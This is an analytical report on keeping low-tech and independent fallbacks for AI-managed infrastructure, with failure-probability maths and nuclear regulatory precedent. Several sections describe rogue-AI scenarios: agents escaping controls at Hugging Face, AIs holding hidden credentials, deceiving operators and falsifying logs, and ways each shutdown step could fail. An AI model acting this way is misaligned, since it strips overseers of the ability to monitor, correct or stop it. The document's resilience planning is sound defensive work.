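### Jobs that nobody ever did by hand

Some jobs can't be done by hand, even with more training. No control room has ever balanced thousands of solar panels and home batteries manually, and an operator who sent one command every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to reach 10,000 batteries.

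But the fallback only has to keep the service going, so it doesn't have to do everything the AI did. The joint guidance allows operators to fall back on conventional automation as well as manual control. Each battery could follow a fixed rule when it loses contact with the AI, and the operator could choose among a few settings for the whole fleet, such as "stop charging" or "respond only to frequency". Fixed rules would use the batteries less efficiently, so customers might pay more for electricity until the AI came back.

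Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was essential for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. People would still have to notice that the AI was failing, choose the right setting and decide which customers to disconnect if the simple rules couldn't serve everyone. They can practise those decisions even though they could never do the AI's whole job.

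A fixed rule that works for 10,000 batteries may not work for a million, because so many batteries responding at once could disturb the grid. A utility that connects more batteries than its simple rules can handle has no fallback if the AI fails. Utilities should therefore test their fleets without the AI before each large expansion.

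## Which fallbacks would survive a nuclear war or an AI out of control?

Many of the fallbacks that worked in ordinary outages relied on systems that the outage had not damaged. Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco, and Asahi's staff could still send faxes. A large enough catastrophe could also disable the neighbouring grids and the telephone network. The table compares four such catastrophes. In it, "AI layer" means the models and the computers that run them.

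| Scenario | AI layer | Telecoms | Grid power | Stored food | Manual operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with an electromagnetic pulse and loss of data centres | Mostly lost in the affected regions | Mostly lost, but shielded or unplugged radios may work | Lost, perhaps for a year or more | Remains outside bombed areas, for months | Remains where staff and manual controls survive |
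| Vast AI-assisted cyberattack | Unreliable | Partly working | Out in places, with most equipment intact | Remains | Remains where equipment has manual controls |
| AI acting against its operators, with access to infrastructure | Works, but nobody can trust it | Works, but messages may be false | Works until the AI or its opponents cut it | Remains, though the AI may control stock records | Remains if staff have information from another source |
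| Deliberate shutdown of AI, networks or power | Off | Off if authorities shut down the internet | Off wherever authorities cut it | Remains, but is hard to distribute | Remains, without networks to coordinate it |

*The assessments are interpretations.*

Stored food and manual operation survive at least partly in every row, because neither needs a distant computer. But the evidence is thinner than for ordinary outages. It comes from physics and modelling for the first row, from much smaller cyberattacks for the second, and mostly from thought experiments for the last two.

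### Nuclear war and the electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space can produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) explains that the fast first part of the pulse threatens electronics, while a slower part threatens power lines and the equipment connected to them. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the fast part would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. Longer wires pick up more energy, so a control system on a long cable is more vulnerable than an unplugged radio.

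A windowless building with metal siding weakens an electromagnetic field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The AI managing infrastructure could therefore fail for lack of electricity while its chips still worked. Large transformers currently take 12 to 24 months to make (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*), and no data centre stores enough diesel to run that long.

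Moersdorf and colleagues say one nuclear explosion could affect the entire contiguous United States, while Vermeer calculates that it would take 50 to 100 to expose the same area to more than 75% of the peak electromagnetic field. Both can be right, because a higher explosion reaches further but produces a weaker field. A real attack might leave working equipment in many places, which is a good reason to spread spare parts and radios around a country instead of keeping them in one depot.

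### Attacks with AI and attacks by AI

A cyberattack usually leaves most of the physical equipment intact, so crews can restore service by hand if the equipment still has manual controls. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of how well countries could cope with global catastrophes, concludes that more modern grids are less likely to have manual controls. It suggests hardwiring some controls so that nobody can change them remotely.

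AI can make this kind of attack more likely even for a utility that doesn't use AI. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) warns that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws while infrastructure still depends on ageing software. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but they then have to repair them. A flaw in widely used software gives an attacker a way into many utilities at once.

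An AI that acted against its operators would be harder to deal with, because its systems might look normal. Some evidence suggests that AI agents can get into systems they aren't meant to access. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that in 2026, agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), adds that agents have acquired and used accounts and credentials that their operators didn't know about.

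These cases show that agents can reach a real organisation's systems without permission, but not that an agent could run a power grid or would want to. The extreme scenario in Vermeer's paper also depends on the speculative assumptions that an AI is closely integrated with key systems, can keep going without human maintainers and has goals that threaten people on a large scale.

An AI-run fallback might be operated by the same system it was meant to protect against. Suppose a water company keeps a second AI controller in case the first misbehaves, and both are copies of one model. If the first turns against its operators because of something it learned in training, the second may do the same. Using a different model for the second controller would be safer, unless the first AI had the passwords to it.

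Even without a rogue AI, shared flaws and stolen passwords are reason enough to give the fallback a different design and its own passwords.

Operators might not know whether humans or an AI were attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, set about a week later. During that week, a real utility would have had to decide whether to keep using its AI. Keeping it would be sensible if the attackers were human and the AI was helping to find them, but dangerous if the AI was one of the attackers. A utility that could run by hand for a week could turn its AI off instead of guessing.

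Opinions differ on how far engineers could protect infrastructure from a very capable AI. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more hopeful RAND paper, which argues that practical safeguards could work even against a superintelligence. The safer position is the post's view that hardening is difficult but worth attempting. The post's strongest argument for trying is that such safeguards would also stop a person or government from using AI as a weapon.

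### When the remedy removes the fallback

Engineers can normally repair a broken system while its fallback keeps people supplied. If an AI is out of control, the repair may also switch off the fallback. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, to be tried in order.

| Response | Why it might fail | What else it could disable |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The AI hides what it is doing | Nothing |
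| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | It has accounts that nobody knows about | Services that use the same accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control | Every service that uses the model |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The data centre's other customers |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | One missed connection keeps it online | Other traffic on the same connections |
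| 6. Cut its grid power | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad | Homes, hospitals and pumps, if the cut covers a whole area |

*The first two columns condense the ladder of Colgan and colleagues; the third is an interpretation.*

Having six options gives less protection than the number suggests, because their failures may not be independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause several failures itself, by deceiving the people in charge or falsifying what their monitoring shows. If each of the first five options failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail once in 100,000 emergencies. If one rogue AI in 50 could defeat all five, they would fail together about 2,000 times as often.

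The sixth response is also slower than it looks. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. In their scenario, a company runs a moderately dangerous AI on rented computers. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, extorts money and gives the company false logs. If no private firm acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to stop it.

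Finding the right building might also be hard. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many small sites could run it. Colgan and colleagues leave out the worst emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. They also say cutting the power probably wouldn't work if the AI could move to other computers faster than the authorities could act.

Like hospitals, data centres have backup power in case the grid fails. It kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connections. If officials blacked out a whole region to stop an AI in a data centre with 24 hours of diesel, a town with six hours of water in its tower would run out 18 hours before the AI stopped.

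Cutting off only the data centre would leave the town with power, but a sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid. 404 Media reports that power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid with 67 million customers. On the isolated 30-gigawatt grid in the earlier example, suddenly losing 1 gigawatt of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.2 Hz per second until the generators' governors reduced output. A grid could probably withstand the disconnection of one such site, but disconnecting dozens at once might cause the blackout that officials were trying to avoid.

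### Stopping an AI everywhere

Vermeer examines three options the United States could carry out alone, and quickly, if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival.

The most drastic option against an AI out of control is to set off electromagnetic pulses deliberately. Reaching a tenth of the world's land with a strong field would take about 150 nuclear explosions, and other countries might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses could also do more harm to people than to the AI, since data centres may be well shielded and power lines are not. If the AI survived, people would have to fight it without their own electricity, computers and telecoms.

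Shutting down the internet would be less violent but has a similar flaw. One method is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, and people would lose most of their access. A capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so it might lose little.

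Disrupting the routes that carry traffic would affect the AI more, but it would require control of nearly all the main network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Vermeer argues that physically disconnecting everything is impossible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and satellite and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key cables could still disrupt most traffic. But this would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

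The third option is to release other software against the AI. One type would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would find and delete the AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. The first type could also slow down or stop any hospital or utility computer it reached, so it might disable the services it was meant to save even if it stopped the AI.

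Vermeer's main conclusions are that prevention matters most and that countries should plan together before a crisis. Both seem right. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer expects to be better whenever officials can identify the target.

### Fallbacks make it easier to switch AI off

Companies and politicians are working on more precise ways to stop an AI. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports. A bill in the US Congress would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". DW describes this as a way for the company to disable or slow down technical processes, not a physical switch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch itself would be the danger.

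How dangerous it would be depends on what stops with the AI. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm a rogue AI would do if left running, and p the chance that the AI really is out of control. If the shutdown would work, it is worth doing when

p > C ÷ H

Suppose H is $100 billion. If hospitals and utilities can carry on without the AI, the cost of a shutdown, C, might be $1 billion, and officials should act once they think there is a 1% chance that the AI is out of control. Without fallbacks, if C is $30 billion, they should wait until the chance is 30%, by which time the AI may have spread. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that a fallback can help even if nobody uses it, because it lets officials act on weaker evidence. Fallbacks are even more important if shutdowns are automatic, because an operator might get no warning, whereas most commercial withdrawals come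 with some.

### Living without electricity and industry

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled what would happen to harvests of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat if electricity failed worldwide for a long time, whether because of nuclear explosions, a solar storm, a cyberattack or a pandemic. These four crops provide 57% of the calories people eat. The researchers fitted a statistical model to current yields and then reduced the fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery available to farmers in the model.

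In the first year, while some stocks remain, average yields fall by between 15% for soybeans and 37% for wheat. Once they run out, losses range from 35% for rice to 48% for corn and wheat. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial supplies.

These estimates depend on some optimistic assumptions. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farm machinery keeps running on stored diesel in the first year, that lorries can still deliver some supplies, and that people can make and distribute hand tools. The world has about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in stored diesel, and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the diesel is enough if farmers get about three quarters of it. The researchers had no suitable data on seeds or on how well farmers would adapt, so they think the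 real losses would probably be larger. An earlier study put the drop at 60%. The model also makes at least one odd prediction, that rice yields would rise without pesticides.

A 40% smaller harvest wouldn't necessarily mean 40% less food for people, because they could eat corn and soybeans that now go to animals. The world also typically has enough food stored for four to seven months, according to an estimate cited by Moersdorf and colleagues. If people used it only to fill a 30% gap in supply, it would last about 13 to 23 months. But it would have to reach them, and many people live far from where the grain is.

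All of this describes a worldwide loss of industry lasting years. Shutting down the internet for two weeks to contain an AI would hardly affect the harvest, but it could leave food in warehouses because suppliers wouldn't have the orders, as happened on a smaller scale at UNFI and Asahi.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) is more hopeful about food. It says farming at pre-industrial yields, about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year, could feed everyone if people planted more land, grew more beans and potatoes, and fertilised with wood ash. Horses and cattle could pull converted cars, and ships could use sails. People could fill clean bathtubs with drinking water before the pressure failed, then boil it or treat it with bleach, and they could keep warm with home-made wood stoves.

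None of this would help people who didn't know about it, so the plan starts with shortwave radio, which can cross oceans without cables or satellites. Ten large stations would broadcast instructions to 4,000 receivers with their own backup power, at a cost of about $5 million. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that 80% of the world's people live within about 40 kilometres of a planned receiver site, which is a day's journey without motorized transport. The receivers would need a laptop and printer to produce written instructions, so it would be safer to print the most important ones beforehand.

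The whole plan, including testing the instructions and helping governments prepare, would cost roughly $30 million. Denkenberger and colleagues compared its value for humanity's long-term future with that of AI safety research. They used two sets of estimates, one based partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference and the other from Sandberg.

| | Estimates based partly on the poll | Sandberg's estimates |
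|---|---|---|
| Average yearly chance of a near-total global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Average cut in long-term harm from such a loss, if the plan goes ahead | 40% | 3% |
| Confidence that the first dollars do more good than AI safety research | Over 99% | About 99% |
| Confidence that the last dollars do | About 88% | About 50% |
| Ratio of high to low estimates of the good done per dollar | 8,000 | 80 |

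*The high and low estimates are the 95th and 5th percentiles.*

A ratio of 8,000 is too wide to rank the two causes confidently. Denkenberger and colleagues also have ties to research on loss of industry, and their picture of AI dates from 2021. Their more useful finding is that a basic plan would be cheap compared with the roughly $20 billion it would take to protect the US grid alone from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses. The two causes also overlap. They say people might cut off electricity worldwide to stop a rogue AI, in which case preparing for life without electricity would be part of preparing for AI.

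### Preparations that serve both catastrophes

A nuclear war could also cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the ground. Harvests would then fail even in countries whose power and factories still worked. Some of the best preparations for a nuclear winter would be of little use if an AI catastrophe cut off electricity.

| Preparation | In a nuclear winter | If an AI catastrophe stops power or networks |
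|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Helps for months | Helps for months |
| Hand tools and equipment for draught animals | Help where crops still grow | Help |
| Shortwave radio and printed instructions | Help | Help |
| Seeds of local crop varieties | Help if they tolerate cold | Help if they need little fertiliser |
| Factories that make food from natural gas or wood | Help if industry still works | Little use without power |
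| AI-scheduled relief network | Helps if data centres and networks survive | May stop, or be under the AI's control |

*The assessments are interpretations.*

Jehn and colleagues describe the same conflict for whole countries. In a nuclear winter, a large industrial base helps because paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. After a loss of infrastructure, a country does better if it relies little on complex technology. A nuclear war with electromagnetic pulses could cause both problems at once, so the fallbacks in the first four rows of the table are the safest investment.

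An AI-scheduled relief network could still be valuable in a nuclear winter. Countries would need to trade food as their harvests failed, and software could match spare grain with hungry cities faster than people could. The organisers should also have a plan that works without the AI. At half a kilogram of dry food per person, a town of 100,000 needs 50 tonnes a day, which three 20-tonne lorries can carry. A clerk with a printed list of towns, populations and warehouses could send the right number.

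### Should such extreme cases shape everyday design?

An engineer could reasonably object that nobody should design a water company around nuclear war or a rogue AI. These events are rare, their probabilities are mostly guesses, and a grid with fewer digital controls might work worse in normal times. The estimates based partly on the conference poll put the chance of a near-total global loss of industry between 0.01% and 1% per year, or between 0.3% and 26% over 30 years. That range is too wide to determine how much a utility should spend.

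The objection holds for expensive changes that would help only in the worst catastrophes. It is much weaker against keeping hand valves, printed maps and a few weeks of stored food, which also help in floods, cyberattacks and supplier failures. A utility can justify these by the ordinary emergencies it expects, and leave global food plans and shielding against electromagnetic pulses to governments. The extreme cases matter most when a utility is about to remove something that already works. A manual valve that seems useless after ten years without an emergency could be very hard to replace once the factories had stopped.

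## Should fallbacks for catastrophes be kept low-tech?

Hand valves, paper records and other low-tech fallbacks work without software, or with software simple enough to check completely. The argument for keeping them for catastrophes has four premises:

1. A fallback is valuable only if it is independent of the system it backs up.
2. Nobody can show that complex software systems are free of shared flaws.
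3. Simple physical devices don't have those flaws.
4. The added safety is worth the cost.

The premise about independence is slightly too strong. A second program that shares a quarter of the first one's failures still protects against the other three quarters. For this premise, it is enough that a fallback becomes more valuable as β falls. The other premises need more testing, and most of the evidence on them comes from ordinary software and nuclear plants rather than AI controllers.

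### Where the argument came from

In 2003, the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because most of the world's computers had the same weaknesses, so one attack could disable them together. They wanted people to use more kinds of software.

By 2018, Geer also wanted to keep some essential work away from software. *A Rubicon* claims that older manual mechanisms almost never share ways of failing, while software mechanisms almost always do. Geer also distinguishes accidents from attacks. A second pump of the same model protects well against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day, but it does little against an attacker who knows how to break that model, because the same attack works on both. Manual methods are often inefficient, but Geer calls this "a cheap price to pay for robustness and resilience".

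Geer sets a stricter rule for machine learning, that people should never trust a learned algorithm unless they can find out why it made a decision. He wants designers to provide for this before anyone depends on the algorithm, since going back later would be expensive and perhaps impossible. Explanations would help an operator notice bad decisions, but they wouldn't lower β by themselves, because two models could make the same mistake even if both their decisions were clearly explained.

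Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar case in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), a report for a Washington think tank. He argued that digital systems make their users both more powerful and less secure. For example, keeping data in one place is efficient but lets a single attack steal or corrupt far more of it (*Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Danzig's remedies included analog devices that check digital ones, and alternatives that don't use computers at all. *Giving Up On Cybersecurity*, an article on the UCLA Law Review's website, calls such alternatives "low-tech redundancy" and describes them as a failsafe for when security measures fail.

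Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a design method called cyber-informed engineering from similar ideas. Engineers start with the worst things a digital failure could cause and look for ways to prevent them, such as manual controls, changes in procedure or security software. If a faulty command could make a pump burst a pipe, for instance, they might add a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the software does. The method has twelve principles, including simpler design and planning for resilience without assuming any part is secure, according to Industrial Cyber's *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle*. It doesn't favour old technology as such, so an engineer following it could choose a small digital device instead of the valve.

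### What the US pilot produced

After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, a group of US senators wanted to find out whether simpler controls could protect American energy companies. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on their bill, notes that Ukraine relied more on manual technology to run its grid than most American utilities did, and that the attack could have been much worse. The senators introduced versions of the bill in 2016, 2017 and 2019. Geer called the 2017 version "precisely the kind of step that must be taken".

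Congress approved a pilot programme to protect energy systems in December 2019 as part of a defence act. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes a two-year pilot in which the national laboratories would work with energy companies to find new kinds of weakness and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical control systems. The House version of the bill, as reproduced by Bill Sponsor, listed "analog and nondigital control systems" among the technologies to evaluate. Companies took part voluntarily. The Senate bill authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, but gave no agency new power to regulate.

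The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* describes four main results of the work: a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, a searchable list of more than 75 security standards, a model layout for electricity companies' control systems, and a list of 20 kinds of weakness in industrial controls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* dates the strategy to June 2022 and says that some of the products might still be drafts.

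All four could help an engineer design a safer system, but none compares analog controls with digital ones in a trial. The Department of Energy described its final report as "coming soon". Judging by the published results, the pilot gave advocates of low-tech controls a design method and official backing, but it didn't measure whether those controls fail less often than digital ones, or for different reasons.

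### How nuclear regulators treat software

Nuclear power has the longest record of rules on this question. A reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, each of which can help trigger a shutdown if it measures something dangerous. If the channels run identical software, one design error can disable them all. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper, says such a shared failure is less of a worry with analog equipment, which has no software and can't combine as many functions.

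Software also brings new kinds of failure. *SECY-22-0076* (2022), a letter from the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, mentions processors that freeze without warning and programs that don't finish all their safety tasks in time.

The 1993 policy on diverse backups and manual controls requires a company that wants to use digital controls to assess whether the plant has enough layers of protection and enough diversity. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the company must then work out what would happen if a shared failure also disabled the digital controls. The results determine where it needs a backup.

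The backup can be ordinary equipment if its quality is good enough, and operators can work it by hand if they have enough time. According to Dorman, the manual controls have to let operators control the nuclear reaction, cool the core, keep enough coolant in the reactor, seal the containment building and keep that building intact. NRC staff originally wanted these controls hardwired, meaning connected to the equipment by their own wires, but the commissioners preferred to decide case by case. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still considers it an important principle that operators can shut down a reactor manually, without depending on software.

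The policy therefore allows complex software to do the everyday work, with a simpler system as a backup. A water regulator could similarly let a learned model control a company's pumps, provided that staff could also start them from a panel that doesn't depend on the model.

#### The industry's case for a change

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked for a more flexible policy. Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, says the NRC wrote its rules when digital controls were new to nuclear plants and had few standards. The aviation and chemical industries, among others, have since used digital controls widely in safety work. One utility told the association that digital upgrades had cut emergency shutdowns linked to feedwater controls by 95%, and those linked to turbine controls by 74% at one type of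 reactor and 83% at another.

These are large improvements, and a plant with fewer emergency shutdowns relies on its protection system less often. But they come from one utility, which upgraded the controls that run the plant, not the protection system that shuts it down. They are good evidence that software can lower q, the failure rate of an individual system, but provide no evidence about β between redundant safety channels.

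Campbell argues more convincingly that a diverse backup built from the same wrong requirements as the main system will contain the same mistake. Research found that mistakes in requirements were the leading contributor to nuclear accidents, and Bishop's review of software experiments found the same weakness in diverse systems. Extra equipment also makes a plant more complicated, and aviation experts have linked the complexity of diverse systems to aircraft accidents.

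Campbell would put more trust in modern hazard analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an unsafe situation to the commands and missing information that could produce it. Researchers gave teams digital designs without telling them about known defects, and the teams found errors that traditional reviews of diversity had not dealt with effectively. This is a good reason to use hazard analysis, but it doesn't show that the teams would find every shared error. Campbell accepts that diversity and hazard analysis complement each other.

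#### The regulator's conditions

The commissioners changed the policy in 2023. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, a company can propose other protections instead of a diverse backup, but its evidence must be stronger where the risk is greater. It still has to analyse each possible shared failure and show that it can prevent or limit the failure, or that the failure would add little risk. If it can't, it must provide a diverse backup.

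Dorman says engineers don't yet have enough experience to estimate the probability of a shared digital failure with confidence. For the most important safety systems, NRC staff therefore won't approve a calculation that uses a low probability justified by good design. The company has to use a deliberately pessimistic value instead and calculate how much the risk to the plant would rise.

Suppose an accident that needs one automatic safety function happens once in 10,000 years, and the analyst assumes that the software fails every time. If operators can do the job by hand nine times in ten, the accident would damage the reactor core once in 100,000 years. US guidance generally treats an increase of less than once in a million years as very small. This risk is ten times that threshold, so the company would have to do more work. If the accident happens only once in a million years, the same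 calculation gives core damage once in 10 million years, and a diverse automatic backup would add little.

The industry also wanted more freedom over manual controls. Dorman opposed this because, without independent displays and controls, operators couldn't run critical functions by hand after a shared software failure. The commissioners nevertheless added a sentence that lets a company propose a different approach if its plant design is comparably safe. NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) updated the matching guidance for reviewers the next year.

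This precedent supports the low-tech argument only in part. After thirty years, the NRC no longer insists on a diverse backup for every serious shared failure, but it also won't accept a developer's assurance that such failures are improbable. An AI-managed water company could use the same test. It would assume that its model fails everywhere at once, then work out what customers would lose. The company would need a low-tech fallback for that model if customers would lose their water, but not if they would lose only some efficiency. This pessimistic assumption is at least as reasonable for a learned model as for a reactor's safety software, which is usually much easier to analyse.

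### Can better reliability make up for shared failures?

AI might make each system so much more reliable that customers are better off even though the systems share more failures. RAND's simulated cold week, in which AI more than doubled energy reserves, shows that the benefits can be large. The beta-factor formula gives the point at which they stop being large enough:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

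| Two similar systems | q | β | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00059, or 1 in 1,700 |
| With AI, same β | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00027, or 1 in 3,700 |
| With AI, break-even | 0.005 | 0.114 | 0.00059, or 1 in 1,700 |
| With AI, much higher β | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.00102, or 1 in 980 |

*All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured β for AI-managed infrastructure.*

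If AI halves q, β can slightly more than double before customers are worse off. Two small forecasting models on a utility's own computers might well keep β below that limit, but a service and fallback that both depend on one hosted model would push it far above.

But a utility can use AI for the service and something simpler for the fallback. The formula above is for similar systems. For two very different ones, it is easier to write

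P(both fail) = q × (β + (1 − β)u)

where q is now the failure rate of the main system alone and u is the chance that the fallback is broken for a reason of its own. Take a main system run by AI, with q at 0.005. With a second AI system as the fallback, β at 0.2 and u at 0.005, both fail about 1 time in 980. Now replace the fallback with a clumsy manual one that is broken 5% of the time but has a β of only 0.01. Both fail about 1 time in 3,400. The manual fallback is ten times less reliable by itself, and customers still lose everything less than a third as often.

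In a catastrophe, this difference matters more and the reliability of the main system matters less. If a war or a huge cyberattack has already stopped the main system, q is effectively 1, and the outcome depends on whether the fallback works. In this example, the AI fallback fails 20% of the time and the manual one 6%. Preventing hundreds of ordinary outages doesn't make the AI fallback any better in this situation. A utility could reasonably use AI for ordinary failures and still keep a manual fallback for the worst ones. However, the same catastrophe could also raise β for the manual fallback, for example by killing or displacing its operators.

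### Old equipment fails too

Cold weather can stop many pumps and valves at once, whatever controls them. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the US president's science advisers, describes the Texas power crisis of 2021, which left more than 4.5 million homes without electricity in freezing weather. The main cause was the failure of physical equipment. The group that prepared the report included Danzig and Geer, so it was hardly biased against low-tech equipment. Geer's claim that manual mechanisms almost never fail together is much too strong if it is meant to cover storms, floods and cold.

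A low-tech fallback should be simple, but it doesn't need to be old. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines canceled 16,700 flights and stranded about two million passengers when an outdated system for reassigning crews collapsed. A company that kept such a system as a fallback would have to worry about both its complexity and its age.

Low-tech equipment does have a clear advantage against attackers. PCAST points out that people can carry out a digital attack from far away, against an immense number of systems at once. Someone who wanted to jam 10,000 hand valves would have to send people to all of them.

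#### Equipment that nobody tests

A valve that nobody has turned for ten years may have rusted in place. The quick estimate for black-start plants, which multiplies the yearly fault rate by half the years between tests, is too high for such long gaps. If λ is the yearly rate of hidden faults and T is the number of years between tests, the exact average is

u = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λT

With λ again at 0.05, u is about 2.5% if staff test the valve every year and 21% if they test it only every ten years. Just before the ten-year test, it reaches 39%.

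| Time between tests of the manual fallback | Chance that it is broken when needed | Chance that service and fallback both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.2% | 1 in 17,000 |
| One year | 2.5% | 1 in 5,800 |
| Three years | 7% | 1 in 2,500 |
| Ten years | 21% | 1 in 900 |

*Illustrative figures, with q = 0.005 for the AI-run service and β = 0.01. Tests find every fault, and staff repair it immediately.*

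The AI fallback in the earlier example left customers with nothing 1 time in 980. A manual fallback that staff test every ten years is slightly worse, so a utility that buys low-tech equipment and then neglects it may gain no safety.

The test also has to use the whole fallback. Starting a hospital's generator in its own room doesn't reveal a fault in the circuits that carry the power upstairs. If a yearly test misses one hidden fault in five, and those faults are fixed only in an overhaul every ten years, the average chance that the equipment is broken rises from 2.5% to about 7%.

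Geer proposes that people should be able to live normally without digital services. A practical reason to accept this is that everyday use tests the equipment they would rely on. His main example is cash, which he said in 2018 only one US state, Massachusetts, required shops to accept. Every cash sale tests whether the shop still has change, a working drawer and a cashier who can count. In ACM Queue, Geer describes people who refuse digital systems as "a kind of fail-safe" for society. He complains that the investment company Fidelity had stopped accepting written instructions from customers. Once a company stops accepting paper, its staff will soon forget how to process it.

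Using a low-tech fallback every day takes time, and an ambulance service couldn't dispatch a tenth of its vehicles on paper just for practice without risking patients' lives. A food wholesaler could more safely process one shop's order by hand each week, with a different shop and different staff each time.

### How much service is enough?

Low-tech fallbacks usually serve fewer people, or serve them less well. Before choosing one, an operator has to decide on a minimum level of service. PCAST proposes writing it as a limit, such as "no more than X people" without water for more than Y days. It leaves X and Y to the agencies and companies responsible for each kind of infrastructure. It also wants companies to plan how they would operate at a reduced level for a set time, and to stress-test those plans.

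Suppose a town's 100,000 people normally use 150 litres of water each per day, and the water company can pump a fifth of that by hand, or 30 litres per person. Humanitarian agencies commonly plan for at least 15 litres per person a day in emergencies, for drinking, cooking and washing. Thirty litres is therefore enough for everyone's basic needs, with some left for hospitals, but only if the company can distribute it across the town. If the water reaches just the districts nearest the pumps, a fifth of the town will use the whole supply at the normal rate, leaving none for everyone else.

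How the company measures service can decide which fallback looks better. Take the occasions when the main system has failed:

| | AI fallback | Manual fallback, tested yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Service when it works | Full | One fifth |
| Chance that it works | 80% | 97% |
| Average share of normal supply | 80% | 19% |
| Chance that people get the minimum | 80% | 97% |

*These figures use the same illustrative inputs as before.*

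The average is a sensible measure for yoghurt, because a shopper who finds half the usual amount is only inconvenienced. It is a poor measure for drinking water, because losing four fifths of the supply is a hardship but losing all of it soon drives people out of the town. A company that worries about partial and total losses could keep both fallbacks and use the manual one last. If the two failed independently, customers would have no water in only about 0.7% of the main system's failures.

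Staff also need to know which parts of a damaged system they can safely use. In 2021, a ransomware attack hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the US East Coast. The pipeline could still run, but the company shut down 5,500 miles of it for four days. PCAST blames fear and a poor understanding of how the digital and physical parts were connected. Extra hand valves wouldn't have helped while managers were afraid to open them. A written description of the minimum service and the equipment it needs might have helped them decide what to keep running.

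Some services, such as balancing thousands of home batteries, cannot be run manually at even a minimum useful level. Their fallback has to be either a second complicated system or a simple automatic one.

### A simple digital backup

A small digital controller can react in milliseconds and still be simple enough to check. If it reads ten on/off sensors and has no memory, it has only 1,024 possible input combinations, and an engineer can test them all in seconds. Adding 20 bits of memory, so that its response also depends on what happened before, raises the number of combinations to about a billion. Testing them all at 1,000 per second takes 12 days. A controller with 64 on/off inputs would take about 585,000 years, even at a million tests per second. A learned model that reads hundreds of measurements, each with thousands of possible values, has far too many possible inputs to test completely.

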